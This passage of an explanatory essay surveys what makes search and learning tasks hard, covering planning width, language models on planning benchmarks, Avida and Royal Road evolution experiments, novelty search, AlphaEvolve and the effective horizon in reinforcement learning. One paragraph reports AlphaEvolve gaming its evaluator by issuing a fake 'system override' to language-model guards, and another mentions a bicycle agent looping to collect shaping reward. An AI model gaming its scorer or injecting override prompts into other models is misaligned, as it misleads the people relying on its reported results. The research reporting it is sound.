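Lipovetzky and Geffner turned this idea into a measurement. Their algorithm explores outward from the starting state and discards any new state unless it makes some fact true for the first time in the search. If that fails, the algorithm starts again and keeps states that produce a new pair of facts, then a new triple, and so on. The group size at which it succeeds is the problem's effective width. The amount of search grows roughly as nʷ for n facts and width w, so problems with small widths are easy. The algorithm doesn't estimate distance to the goal, and uses the goal only to recognise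 when it has been reached.

They split competition problems from 37 domains into 37,921 problems with a single goal each. Averaged over the domains, 37% of these had effective width 1, 51% had width 2, and under 12% had more. The algorithm solved 91% of them, about as many as a search guided by a standard distance estimate, while plain breadth-first search solved only 23%. (More than half came from one very easy domain, and without it the 91% would be about 79%.)

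Single goals are therefore mostly easy, and the difficulty comes from combining them. Lipovetzky and Geffner's planner SIW searches until one more goal is true, checks that the goals achieved so far needn't be undone, and then searches again from that state. It solved 819 of the 1,150 full problems, against 789 for the planner with the distance estimate. In Blocksworld with an arm, where h⁺ has arbitrarily deep local minima, SIW solved all 50 problems. In Floortile, robots paint a pattern on a floor and can't walk over painted tiles. Each tile is easy to paint on its own, but SIW solved none of the 20 full problems, because painting tiles in the wrong order can cut a robot off from those still unpainted.

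These results weaken the claim that h⁺ explains why benchmarks are easy. Lipovetzky and Geffner object that Hoffmann's analysis doesn't show "whether it's the use of this heuristic that makes these domains easy". In another experiment, a planner that only counted remaining subgoals solved 776 of the 1,150 problems. When it also preferred states with new facts and actions that looked useful, it solved 965 without any distance estimate, compared with 909 for FF. But it still used the idea behind h⁺, because it found its subgoals by ignoring deletes. Width is not a full explanation either, since Bonet and Geffner (2023), in *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width*, note that there was still no good explanation for why so many benchmarks have small width. They link small width to simple general strategies that solve every problem in a domain.

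### Do language models find the same domains hard?

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models on 45 newly generated problems from each of eight domains. For each problem, a model received the formal description, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and a program checked the finished plan. The models could reason at length before answering but got no outside signal of progress. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 problems, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best conventional planner solved 234.

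Six of the domains also appear in the 2012 tests of SIW, but with different problems. LAMA is a conventional planner that relies partly on ignoring deletes.

| Domain | SIW (2012) | LAMA, of 45 | GPT-5, of 45 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miconic | 50 of 50 | 45 | 35 | 36 |
| Blocksworld | 50 of 50 | 28 | 21 | 34 |
| Transport | 21 of 30 | 33 | 27 | 30 |
| Rovers | 27 of 40 | 34 | 14 | 16 |
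| Sokoban | 3 of 30 | 21 | 15 | 15 |
| Floortile | 0 of 20 | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| Childsnack | – | 18 | 38 | 44 |
| Spanner | – | 15 | 45 | 45 |

SIW's success rates rank the six shared domains in much the same order as the language models' do, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 for both. The three domains in which GPT-4.1 solved nothing (Rovers, Sokoban and Floortile) were also GPT-5's three worst. So whether a simple search can achieve a domain's goals one at a time gives some indication of when language models master that domain. But six domains is a very small sample, and only three of the eight appear in Hoffmann's study, so these results barely test his classes. GPT-5 does best in Miconic, which is in his easiest class, and worse in Blocksworld and Rovers, which aren't, but Gemini 3.1 Pro does nearly as well in Blocksworld as in Miconic.

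Across all eight domains, the rank correlation between GPT-5 and LAMA is exactly zero. GPT-5's correlation with DecStar, another conventional planner in the study, is 0.8, so results also differ between conventional planners. The Spanner domain shows how GPT-5 and LAMA can differ. A worker walks down a one-way corridor, collects spanners that each work only once, and tightens nuts at the far end. Under h⁺, which ignores deletes, one spanner is enough for all the nuts, so there is no reason to pick up a second. A worker who runs out cannot go back for more. A language model needs only the rule "pick up every spanner on the way", and GPT-5 solved all 45 problems while LAMA solved 15.

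Similarly, Corrêa and colleagues found that in Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often puts every block on the table first and then builds the stacks. This strategy escapes the local minima that trap a planner following h⁺, and it lets the model achieve the remaining subgoals in order, from the bottom up. A learner that knows a good general strategy can dismantle a stack without needing a signal that this is progress.

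Such strategies may come from pretraining, since Blocksworld has been a textbook example for decades. Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string to test how much the models relied on familiar words. GPT-5 dropped from 205 solved problems to 152, but Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped only from 245 to 231. In its reasoning, Gemini still recognised Blocksworld, Transport, Floortile and Sokoban from their structure. It never recognised the other four domains, yet it solved only seven fewer problems across them, so recalling a known domain can't account for most of its success.

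Familiarity with a puzzle wasn't enough to make it easy either. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised Sokoban, a warehouse puzzle in which a box pushed into a corner can never come out, even when its names were disguised. Sokoban was still the model's worst domain, with or without the original names.

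## What does artificial evolution show about intermediate rewards?

In artificial evolution, a researcher can add or remove rewards without changing the rest of the task, which helps isolate their effect. Comparing planning domains can't isolate the effect of progress signals, because the domains differ in many ways besides the quality of those signals.

### A ladder of logic functions

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) ran this kind of experiment in Avida, a software world of small programs that copy themselves. Each program is a loop of instructions from a set of 26. Copying errors sometimes change, add or remove an instruction. The world has room for 3,600 programs and each new copy overwrites an existing one, so programs that copy themselves faster become more common.

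A program gets more processing time, and so copies itself faster, if it can perform logic functions on 32-bit strings. Each of nine rewarded functions multiplies the program's processing time by 2ⁿ, where n is the smallest number of NAND ("not both") operations needed to build it. NAND is the only logic operation in the instruction set. The reward is a factor of 2 for NAND, 4 for AND, 8 for OR, 16 for XOR and 32 for EQU, which outputs a 1 wherever two input strings agree. EQU is the hardest of the nine, requiring five NAND operations, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it has 19 instructions.

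An output with even one wrong bit earns no reward. The ancestor of every population could copy itself but could not perform any logic functions, and no single mutation could enable it to perform even the easiest one. The rewards are therefore steps separated by gaps, as in a version of Jump with several small gaps instead of one large one.

When all nine functions earned rewards, EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When only EQU earned a reward, it evolved in none of 50. These populations tested about a billion programs in total, an average of 21.5 million each, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions were rewarded. They tested more because their genomes tended to be smaller and they reproduced faster. The experiment shows that intermediate rewards made a large difference, but it doesn't show that EQU is impossible without them, because zero successes in 50 populations is compatible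 with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

No particular intermediate reward was necessary for EQU to evolve. Lenski and colleagues set up 36 more environments, each of which left one or two of the simpler functions unrewarded, and ran ten populations in each. EQU evolved at least once in every environment and in 124 of the 360 populations (34%). The rate was 46% under the full set of rewards, but chance could explain the difference (p = 0.08). So a forecaster may not need to know which intermediate steps a learner will take, as long as there are enough of them.

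The simpler functions helped because evolution could reuse their code. In the lineage examined most closely, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions. Removing any one of 35 of them destroyed EQU, and 22 of those 35 were also necessary for simpler functions. In principle, 16 mutations could have turned the ancestor into a program that performs EQU, but the rewards led the successful lineages along much longer routes that evolution could find, which took between 51 and 721 steps.

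Some of the mutations that led to EQU were harmful. In the same lineage, the mutation just before EQU appeared broke NAND and cut the program's expected rate of reproduction by more than half. Only two programs ever had this genotype. In a descendant of one of them, the next mutation broke AND but produced EQU. Losing AND lowered the expected rate of reproduction by a factor of 4, while gaining EQU raised it by a factor of 32. When the researchers reversed the mutation that had broken NAND, the new program could no longer perform EQU. Three of the 23 successful lineages depended on a harmful mutation immediately before EQU.

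Barton and Zuidema (2003), in *Evolution*, find this less surprising than it may seem. If a mutation arises at rate μ₁ and reduces fitness by a fraction s, it lasts for about 1/s generations. A second mutation that turns it into an advantage arises at rate μ₂, so useful pairs appear at a rate of about μ₁μ₂/s. Mutation rates are high enough for such pairs to appear fairly often in Avida, but not in most real organisms. A search can therefore cross a small dip in the score if it makes enough attempts, as it can cross a narrow gap in Jump.

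Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a complex function, EQU, that builds on simpler, useful ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires exactly this, and that EQU never evolved when the simpler functions went unrewarded. This is a good answer if the question is whether complex features can evolve at all. It helps a forecaster less, because the researchers knew that NAND operations combine into EQU and could reward the intermediate functions accordingly. The experiment shows how much intermediate rewards help, but not how many real tasks have them.

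### When more rewards slowed the search

Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992), in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, designed a scoring system with intermediate rewards that they expected to be ideal for a genetic algorithm, but they found that some of the rewards did harm. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of strings, copies the high-scoring ones, and combines and mutates them. In their design, each string has 64 bits in eight blocks of eight. A block of all ones earns 8 points. Completing both blocks of a neighbouring pair earns another 16, completing a half of the string another 32, and completing the whole string another 64.

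According to the building-block hypothesis, genetic algorithms work by finding good short pieces and joining them into longer ones through crossover. The bonuses for pairs and halves should then help the search reach the full string. Mitchell and colleagues tested this by removing those bonuses and keeping only the points for single blocks and for the finished string. They expected the search to slow down, but across 50 runs of each version, the average time fell from 590 generations to 427.

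They traced the result to what they called hitchhiking. A string that completes the first two blocks scores 32, while a string with one block scores 8, so copies of the first string take over the population within a few generations. Any zeros in the rest of that string spread with it, and the population loses blocks that other strings had completed. Without the pair bonus, the same string scores only 16 and spreads more slowly, which gives the other blocks more time to combine with it.

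*When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?* (1994), by the same researchers, compares the genetic algorithm with simpler methods on a version that rewards only the eight blocks. The number of evaluations is the number of strings the algorithm scores before it finds the best one.

| Search method | What earns points | Average evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | Blocks, pairs, halves, whole string | About 75,500 |
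| Genetic algorithm | Blocks, whole string | About 54,700 |
| Genetic algorithm | Blocks | 61,334 |
| Hill climber that accepts equal scores | Blocks | 6,179 |
| Two hill climbers that accept only improvements | Blocks | No success within 256,000 |
| Idealised genetic algorithm | Blocks | About 700 (calculated) |

The second and third rows are almost the same test, because the reward for the whole string arrives only when the search is over. The third row averages 200 runs, so the harm from the extra bonuses may be somewhat smaller than the original comparison suggests.

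The successful hill climber works like the (1+1) algorithm, except that it flips exactly one random bit at each step. Most flips leave the score unchanged, and Mitchell and Forrest explain in *Fitness Landscapes* that accepting them lets the search explore plateaus. Completing a block would take about 301 flips if every flip fell within it. Since flips fall anywhere in the string, and those in finished blocks are wasted, the expected total is about 301 × 8 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8), or 6,549, which is close to the measured figure.

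The rewards for single blocks were themselves intermediate rewards, and they made the search feasible. Without them, the landscape would be a Needle with 64 bits, which would take the hill climber more than 10¹⁹ steps. The learner got slower only when researchers added a second layer of rewards, so these results are weaker evidence against the hypothesis than they might seem.

The extra bonuses also made the score a less accurate measure of how many blocks were complete. A string with two completed blocks that form a pair scores 32, while a string with three completed blocks from different pairs scores only 24. This can't be the whole explanation, because the genetic algorithm still took ten times as long as the hill climber when the score only counted completed blocks. Hitchhiking was at least part of the reason.

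The idealised algorithm in the last row has an unfair advantage because it can detect when a block is complete. It generates random strings, each of which tests all eight blocks at once, and saves any block that is correct. Like Simon's thief, who can hear which dial is correct, it receives feedback on each part, while the other methods receive only the total score.

Mitchell and colleagues then tried to design rewards that a real genetic algorithm could use. They doubled the string to 128 bits, raised the population from 128 to 500 and made the reward for each new level small. The genetic algorithm now completed a group of four blocks about twice as often as the hill climber, and did so faster. Neither method completed a group of eight within a million evaluations. Several things had changed at once, so it isn't clear how much the smaller rewards contributed.

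### Ignoring a misleading score

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, studied mazes where, unlike on the Royal Road, the score often doesn't point towards the solution. They evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot, and scored each network by how close the robot was to the exit when time ran out. So a dead end that stops just short of the exit is a local optimum.

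Their alternative, novelty search, rewards a robot for ending up somewhere new, whether or not it is near the exit. The score is the average distance between the robot's final position and the nearest final positions of other robots, both in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones. For comparison, they also ran the same algorithm with random scores.

| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to the exit | Random scores |
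|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

In the medium maze, closeness to the exit was a useful signal: searches guided by it did much better than searches guided by random scores. But novelty search needed about a third as many evaluations, roughly 18,000 against 56,000. In the hard maze, the robot has to move well away from the exit before it can reach it, and rewarding closeness worked no better than ignoring all feedback. Novelty search and the closeness-based search both received one number per attempt, so signal density can't explain the difference between them.

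Novelty search still depends on a signal that people chose. Lehman and Stanley measured novelty by a robot's final position, which suits a task about reaching a place. The maze walls also helped by limiting the number of new places to find. When two outer walls were removed, robots could keep finding new places in the empty space outside, and novelty search solved only 5 mazes in 100. The method did not depend on using final position alone, though, since it still worked consistently in the enclosed maze when the researchers compared robots by 200 positions along the route.

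A search can overcome a misleading score without abandoning the objective. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) splits the objective into parts and uses lexicase selection, which chooses parents by comparing candidates on one part at a time, in random order. A candidate that excels at one part can then survive even if its total score is poor. The paper reports that this method solves deceptive problems without explicitly rewarding variety.

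### Evolution with language models

Random mutation usually breaks a program, so evolving long ones used to be slow, but a language model can propose sensible changes. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) keeps a population of programs, shows some of the better ones to a language model, and asks for improved versions. Automatic evaluators then run and score the new versions, and the process repeats.

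In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. Many of these ask for an object with extreme properties, such as the largest set of grid points that contains no isosceles triangle. AlphaEvolve usually evolved programs that search for the object, rather than writing down the object itself. Each program had a fixed time limit, such as 100 seconds, and was scored on the best object it found. One slow call to a language model could start a fast search through millions of candidates. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the problems and improved on it in several.

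The language model also changes the landscape, because two programs are now neighbours if the model is likely to turn one into the other. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, evolved 10 to 20 lines of code and needed millions of samples from its model, whereas AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines with thousands of samples. One early success can still take over the population. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes safeguards against this, including dividing the population into separate "islands" and keeping the best program of each of many types.

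Such a system needs an automatic scorer because it produces thousands of candidates and has to rank them to choose what to show the model next. A human judge would be far too slow. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) concludes that this kind of discovery is confined to fields with evaluators, and that complex biology, clinical medicine and social science often lack evaluators that are clear and easy to run. Formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof of correctness, can supply some of the missing evaluators. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) uses it with teams of AI agents to improve quantum algorithms for chemistry and fusion research.

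The time it takes to write an evaluator varies widely. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed at most a few hours to set up a problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that guided it to valid solutions. Mathematical problems like those Georgiev and colleagues chose often come with a quantity to maximise, while in other fields people may discover what they want only after they see the results of optimising for a bad score.

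### Smooth scores and near misses

Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve excels when the score is smooth enough to climb and sometimes struggles when it isn't. One of their examples asks whether seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius can all touch one another. An obvious score is the number of touching pairs, from 0 to 21. But two cylinders placed at random almost never touch exactly, and moving them closer together doesn't change the count until they do. The team instead used the distances between the cylinders' axes, which should be 2 for cylinders of radius 1:

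loss = sum over all pairs of (2 − distance)²

Every small movement now changes the score. Within two hours, AlphaEvolve reduced the loss to about 10⁻²³, close enough to zero for mathematicians to attempt a rigorous proof with known methods. The team reports that the smooth score made the search faster and more successful, but gives no figures for the other score. Both scores describe the same task and have the same perfect solutions, so the quality of the feedback depends partly on how the evaluator is written.

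With eight cylinders, AlphaEvolve couldn't reduce the loss below 0.003, which suggests that no solution exists. In other problems, a near miss was harder to interpret. The "happy ending" problem is to find how many points in the plane, no three on a line, guarantee that some k of them form a convex polygon. The conjectured answer is 2ᵏ⁻² + 1. The team had AlphaEvolve search for that many points with no such polygon, which would disprove the conjecture, and scored each attempt by the number of such polygons it contained. For every k up to 8, AlphaEvolve got the count down to one. Mathematicians had already proved that zero is impossible for k up to 6, so a count of one gave no reason to think that AlphaEvolve was close to reaching zero.

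The system also exploited errors in its evaluators. In one experiment it had to solve a logic puzzle by questioning three guards, played by cheap language models, about which door hid a $110 prize. It soon found questions that would always win if the guards reasoned perfectly, but they often didn't, so it won $83 on average. Over many iterations it switched from clearer wording to a fake "system override" that told the guard to answer truthfully, which earned the full $110. The score measured money won, so it didn't favor solving the puzzle over manipulating the guards.

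### Results from 2026

Open-source systems such as OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and *CodeEvolve* (2025) have made the method widely available. *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* (2026) lists two newer systems, TTT-Discover and PACEvolve++, that also learn during the search which changes to propose or how to advise on them.

Evaluators have also begun to return more than a score. In *EvoX* (2026), the evaluator can pass on logs and other records of a program's run, and the search strategy itself evolves. *The Little Scientist* (2026) goes further by dropping the large population. Its model predicts why a change should help, tests it, and receives a detailed breakdown of where the result failed. It reached a top-ranked result with 2,100 model calls, while FunSearch had needed two million programs for one mathematical construction. The two systems worked on different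 problems and used different generations of language models, so the detailed feedback can't explain the whole difference. But the approach resembles the idealised algorithm on the Royal Road, which was fast because it had information about which parts of a string were right.

Older methods can still be competitive when they have a good score to guide them. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) looked for error-correcting codes for quantum computers. On a measure of how much information the codes can hold, which a computer can calculate exactly, a conventional genetic algorithm reached 1,037 with 14,000 evaluations, while the search with a language model reached 704 with 213,000. On a measure that also counts protection against errors, the language model's best code scored 12, while the genetic algorithm's codes scored at most 4 in the cases checked.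 Neither comparison was fair, because the genetic algorithm got no feedback on protection and the score used in the language model's search overestimated protection for much of the work.

Comparisons between these systems also tend to rest on very few runs. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) notes that researchers usually run a method once, or at most three times, for a fixed number of iterations, and argues that this isn't enough to rank methods. Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times on their hard maze, and Lenski and colleagues evolved 50 populations with each of their two main reward schemes. In this respect, the older experiments are better evidence about feedback than most of the newer ones.

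Georgiev and colleagues thought AlphaEvolve was best at finding new combinations of standard ideas, and probably the wrong tool for problems that require a deep new insight. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that OpenAI's language models have since resolved many of Paul Erdős's open problems, so the limit applies to this kind of search and not to AI in general.

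## What predicts whether reinforcement learning will solve a task?

Suppose a reinforcement learner faces a task with T steps and A possible actions at each step, and only one of the Aᵀ possible sequences earns a reward. Like Simon's safe without the clicks, the task gives no sign of partial progress. The learner needs about Aᵀ/2 attempts for an even chance of finding the right sequence (half a million with four actions and ten steps), and it may have to try nearly all Aᵀ. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) proves that no algorithm can do noticeably better on every task of this kind.

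Most tasks are much easier than the worst case. In the Atari game Freeway, a chicken crosses a busy road. For the first 50 steps of the game, the worst-case formula gives about 10²⁵ steps of practice, but two standard algorithms found the best policy in under 1.5 million. One was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which makes actions more probable if they turned out better than expected. The other was DQN (deep Q-network), which learns to predict how much reward will follow each action. Both explore largely at random, which raises the question of why random exploration works so well on some tasks and fails completely on others.

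### Judging an action by the random play that follows

Laidlaw and colleagues noticed that in many tasks the best action is also the one after which completely random play earns the most on average. They built a simple algorithm around this, called GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy):

1. From the current position, list every possible sequence of the next k actions.
2. For each sequence, make m attempts at the task. Each attempt repeats the actions already chosen, then follows the sequence, then acts at random until the end.
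3. Average the total reward over the m attempts.
4. Choose the first action of the sequence with the best average, move forward one step, and start again.

GORP does this T times. Each time it tries Aᵏ sequences, with m attempts each, and every attempt lasts T steps. The total is T²Aᵏm steps, which is the same as T² × A^(k + log_A m). The effective horizon is the exponent, for the best choice of k:

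H = min over k of (k + log_A m_k)

Here m_k is the smallest number of attempts that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy when it looks k steps ahead. The cost is then T²Aᴴ. With four actions, looking one step further ahead costs as much as making four times as many random attempts, and either adds 1 to H. (Ajeya Cotra's "horizon length", which forecasters use for how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to a model helped, is a different quantity.)

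### Delayed rewards and sparse rewards

Laidlaw and colleagues use three toy tasks to show what H measures. In all three, each step has only one right action, and a single mistake rules out any further reward. The figures below are for four actions and ten steps.

| Reward | Average total after the right first action | After a wrong one | H | Steps GORP needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the complete correct sequence | 1/262,144 | 0 | Close to 10 | Tens of millions |
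| 1 for each right action, paid at once | 1.33 | 0 | 1 | 400 |
| 1 for each right action, all paid at the end | 1.33 | 0 | 1 | 400 |

In the sparse task, the right first action has the higher average reward, but random play earns nothing unless it also gets the next nine actions right, so GORP needs a huge number of attempts to detect the difference. With a reward for each right action, a single attempt is enough, because the right first action always earns at least 1 and a wrong one earns nothing.

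Giving the same rewards at the end of an episode makes no difference to GORP, which only compares totals. A delayed reward is therefore different from a sparse one. Success depends on whether a better early action raises the average result of the random play that follows it.

Signal density has a weakness as a measure. The task with delayed rewards gives no signal before the end, yet for GORP it is exactly as easy as the task with a reward at every step. The delayed task's final score works like the score in LeadingOnes, so it distinguishes an attempt that went wrong at step nine from one that went wrong at step two. A test of whether AI is slow to master tasks without intermediate signals should therefore use tasks with a pass-or-fail result and treat tasks with a graded final score separately.

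An early reward can also mislead. In another example from the same paper, the correct sequence earns 1, but one of the wrong first actions immediately earns 3/4. Random play almost never completes the correct sequence, so the wrong action earns far more on average. GORP will choose it unless it looks ahead to the end, so H equals T. The extra reward makes the signals denser without making the task easier, much as in Trap.

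Freeway lies between these extremes. At one point in the game, random play earns an average of 0.136 points after the chicken moves up, 0.118 after it waits and 0.116 after it moves down. The differences are small, but the best action has the highest average, and the effective horizon for the 50 steps is at most about 8. By that estimate, GORP needs about 18 million steps, which is more than PPO or DQN needed but far fewer than 10²⁵.

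### The test on 155 environments

To compare H with how real algorithms perform, Laidlaw and colleagues assembled BRIDGE, a dataset of 67 tasks from Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen (a set of computer-generated games) and 33 puzzles from MiniGrid, in which an agent moves around a small grid with keys and doors. For each environment, a program listed every reachable state and the result of every action there. This took up to five days per environment and was feasible only because the researchers shortened the tasks to between 10 and 200 steps. They then trained PPO and DQN for five million steps on each environment. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 environments and DQN in 117.

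They first checked whether always choosing the action with the best average under random play gives an optimal policy.

| Is that policy optimal? | PPO succeeded | PPO failed |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 |
| No | 15 | 36 |

PPO solved 77% of the environments with this property and 29% of those without it. The 24 failures in the first row aren't surprising, because even the sparse toy task has the property. The best action's average may be higher by a margin too small to detect in five million steps. H reflects the size of the margin, because a smaller margin requires more attempts.

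The next comparison was between H and other estimates of how much practice an algorithm needs. The rank correlations cover only the environments that the algorithm solved. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well an estimate separates solved environments from unsolved ones. It is the chance that the estimate rates a randomly chosen environment that PPO solved as easier than a randomly chosen one that it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

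| Estimate based on | Correlation, PPO | Correlation, DQN | AUROC, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All action sequences (worst case) | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Number of states | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Time for random play to try every action in every state | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.78 |
| Lookahead needed if later rewards are ignored | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Practice the other algorithm actually needed | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

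The effective horizon predicted how many samples PPO needed about as well as DQN's actual results did, which is probably close to the best that any measure of the task alone could do. Its estimates were also roughly the right size, typically off by a factor of 31 for PPO, compared with 70 billion for the worst-case formula. The measure in the fourth row differs from the effective horizon mainly in ignoring rewards beyond the lookahead, so its lower scores are some evidence that learners use delayed rewards.

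These results are slightly weaker evidence than 155 separate tests would be, because many of the environments are the same game at different lengths. Breakout and Freeway each appear eight times. The repeats also show that a task's length is a poor predictor of its difficulty. Freeway with 70 steps has an effective horizon of at most 9.1. Skiing also has three actions, but with only ten steps its bound is 10, which is no better than the worst case.

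Complete Atari games of up to 27,000 steps have too many states to list, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared the algorithms directly. GORP with k = 1 beat both PPO and DQN in two of seven games, and one of them in three more. If such a crude method performs about as well as PPO and DQN, they may be succeeding for the same reason it does.

*The Effective Horizon Challenge*, by Laidlaw, Khalil and colleagues, provides more direct evidence. It collects 43 environments chosen for their long effective horizons. These environments have few states, short episodes and extra rewards along the way, which should make them look easy, but PPO solved only 8 and DQN only 12.

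### Adding rewards without changing the best policy

If a task lacks progress signals, its designer can add some, a technique called reward shaping. This can go wrong, as when a program that was supposed to learn to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal instead rode in a loop because it could collect the extra reward again on every lap. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced some well-known failures of shaping to the form of the added reward and described a form that avoids them.

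Their method gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. This could be minus the distance to the goal. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns a bonus:

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. If γ is 1, each step towards the goal adds 1 and each step away subtracts 1, so riding in a loop adds nothing. Over a whole attempt, the potentials in the middle cancel, so the total bonus is Φ(end) − Φ(start). If every attempt starts in the same state and ends with the same potential, the total bonus is always the same, so shaping can't change which policy is best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse, that any other change except rescaling the original rewards may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the task.

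An ideal potential would equal the total reward that perfect play can earn from each state. The best action would then score zero at every step and any worse action would score less, so the learner would never need to look more than one step ahead. But writing down this potential would require having already solved the task.

Because of this cancellation, shaping doesn't change the effective horizon H if all attempts end with the same potential. It adds the same amount to every total that GORP compares. The bonus only moves reward earlier, which can still help PPO and DQN because they learn from the timing of rewards as well as the totals. Shaping lowers H only if it also gives partial credit, so that an attempt that runs out of time near the goal scores more than one that ends far away. But partial credit weakens the guarantee, because a lasting bonus for open doors could make it worthwhile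 to open doors that lead nowhere.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether H predicts the effect of shaping, using 77 shaped versions of the MiniGrid puzzles. The potentials were based on the distance to the goal, the number of open doors and the number of objects picked up. The predicted and actual changes in the amount of practice needed had a correlation of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. For DQN, the estimate that ignores later rewards had a higher correlation, 0.70.

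The paper describes these predictions as accurate, which seems too generous. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 2.4 for PPO and 12 for DQN. Predicting no change would have been off by factors of only 1.3 and 1.9, because shaping usually made little difference. The analysis also covered only puzzles that the algorithm solved both with and without shaping, so it can't show how often shaping turned failure into success, which is what a forecaster would most like to know.

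Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that how much shaping helps also depends on the learner's initial estimates of how good each action is and on the rewards the task already gives. Adding the same constant to every state's potential can make shaping more effective, even though the ranking of states stays the same.

GORP can also start from a trained policy instead of random play. In the sparse toy task, a policy that chooses the right action 90% of the time would complete the remaining nine steps in 39% of attempts, compared with one in 262,144 for random play. Pretraining can therefore shorten the effective horizon without adding any progress signals. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in 82 environments, with starting policies that had learned from human players or from other levels of the same game. The predicted and actual changes in how much training PPO needed had a correlation of 0.57,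 but the typical error (a factor of 2.7) was again larger than the error from predicting no change (2.2).

### Chance, generalisation and the missing map

In all the BRIDGE environments, the same actions always produce the same result, so a learner can succeed by memorising one sequence. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, extended the theory to tasks that involve chance. They defined a stochastic effective horizon:

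H̄ = min over k of (k + log_A(1/Δ_k²))

Δ_k is the smallest difference in value, across all states, between the best action and the next best when the learner looks k steps ahead and assumes random play after that. Δ_k is squared because halving the difference between two averages quadruples the number of attempts needed to tell them apart.

The researchers made the BRIDGE environments unpredictable by adding a 25% chance at each step that the previous action repeats. GORP solved only 26 of the 155. A new algorithm, SQIRL, trains a neural network to predict the results of random play, so it can apply what it learned in one state to similar ones. It looks at most five steps ahead. SQIRL solved 69 environments, compared with 76 for DQN and 96 for PPO. It solved 85% of those that both PPO and DQN could solve, and none that neither could. The amount of practice SQIRL needed correlated more strongly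 with the amount PPO needed (0.83) than the amount DQN needed did (0.48).

This evidence is less direct than the original test, because it compares algorithms' results with each other, not with calculated values of H̄. SQIRL also had an advantage, since the researchers searched for the best settings of k and m in each environment. They present SQIRL as a tool for understanding reinforcement learning, not as a practical alternative to PPO.

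The original effective horizon ignores generalisation. For 15 seconds of Pong, it predicts that learning will take about five billion steps. GORP took over 80 million, while PPO and DQN needed fewer than 500,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suspect that PPO and DQN learn to hit the ball and then reuse that skill in every rally, while GORP has to work out each action separately. Such errors could be much larger for modern AI systems, which bring skills from many other tasks.

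The biggest problem for a forecaster is that calculating H requires a complete map of the task, with every state, action and reward. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) calls H difficult to compute exactly even for small environments. The paper uses simulation to estimate it for random tasks with 4 to 122 states, and notes that this approach would be impractical for Atari games. Nobody can make such a map for running a company or designing a drug. A forecaster could still use the idea behind H by having a current AI system continue from a good partial solution and from a poor one, and checking whether the results differ on average.

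### Language models

Part of the theory carries over to language models. In *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) treat a mathematical answer as a path through a tree, with a new branch for each possible next token and a pass-or-fail reward at the end. They prove that always choosing the token with the highest average reward under random play gives an optimal policy. If no correct answer lies beyond a token, random play from there always earns zero, and if one does, the average is above zero. Choosing the token with the highest average therefore never leads into a branch without a correct answer.

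So a language model needs at most one step of lookahead on such a problem if it knows the averages. The theorem doesn't give the number of attempts needed to estimate them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, choosing tokens at random would produce a particular 20-token answer about once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. This is a vastly larger version of the sparse toy task, and a method based on the theorem is practical only because it starts from a pretrained model. He et al. report that their version of the method beat existing training methods on competition mathematics by 8.2 points with one attempt per problem, and by 16.8 points when a problem counted as solved if any of 256 attempts was correct.

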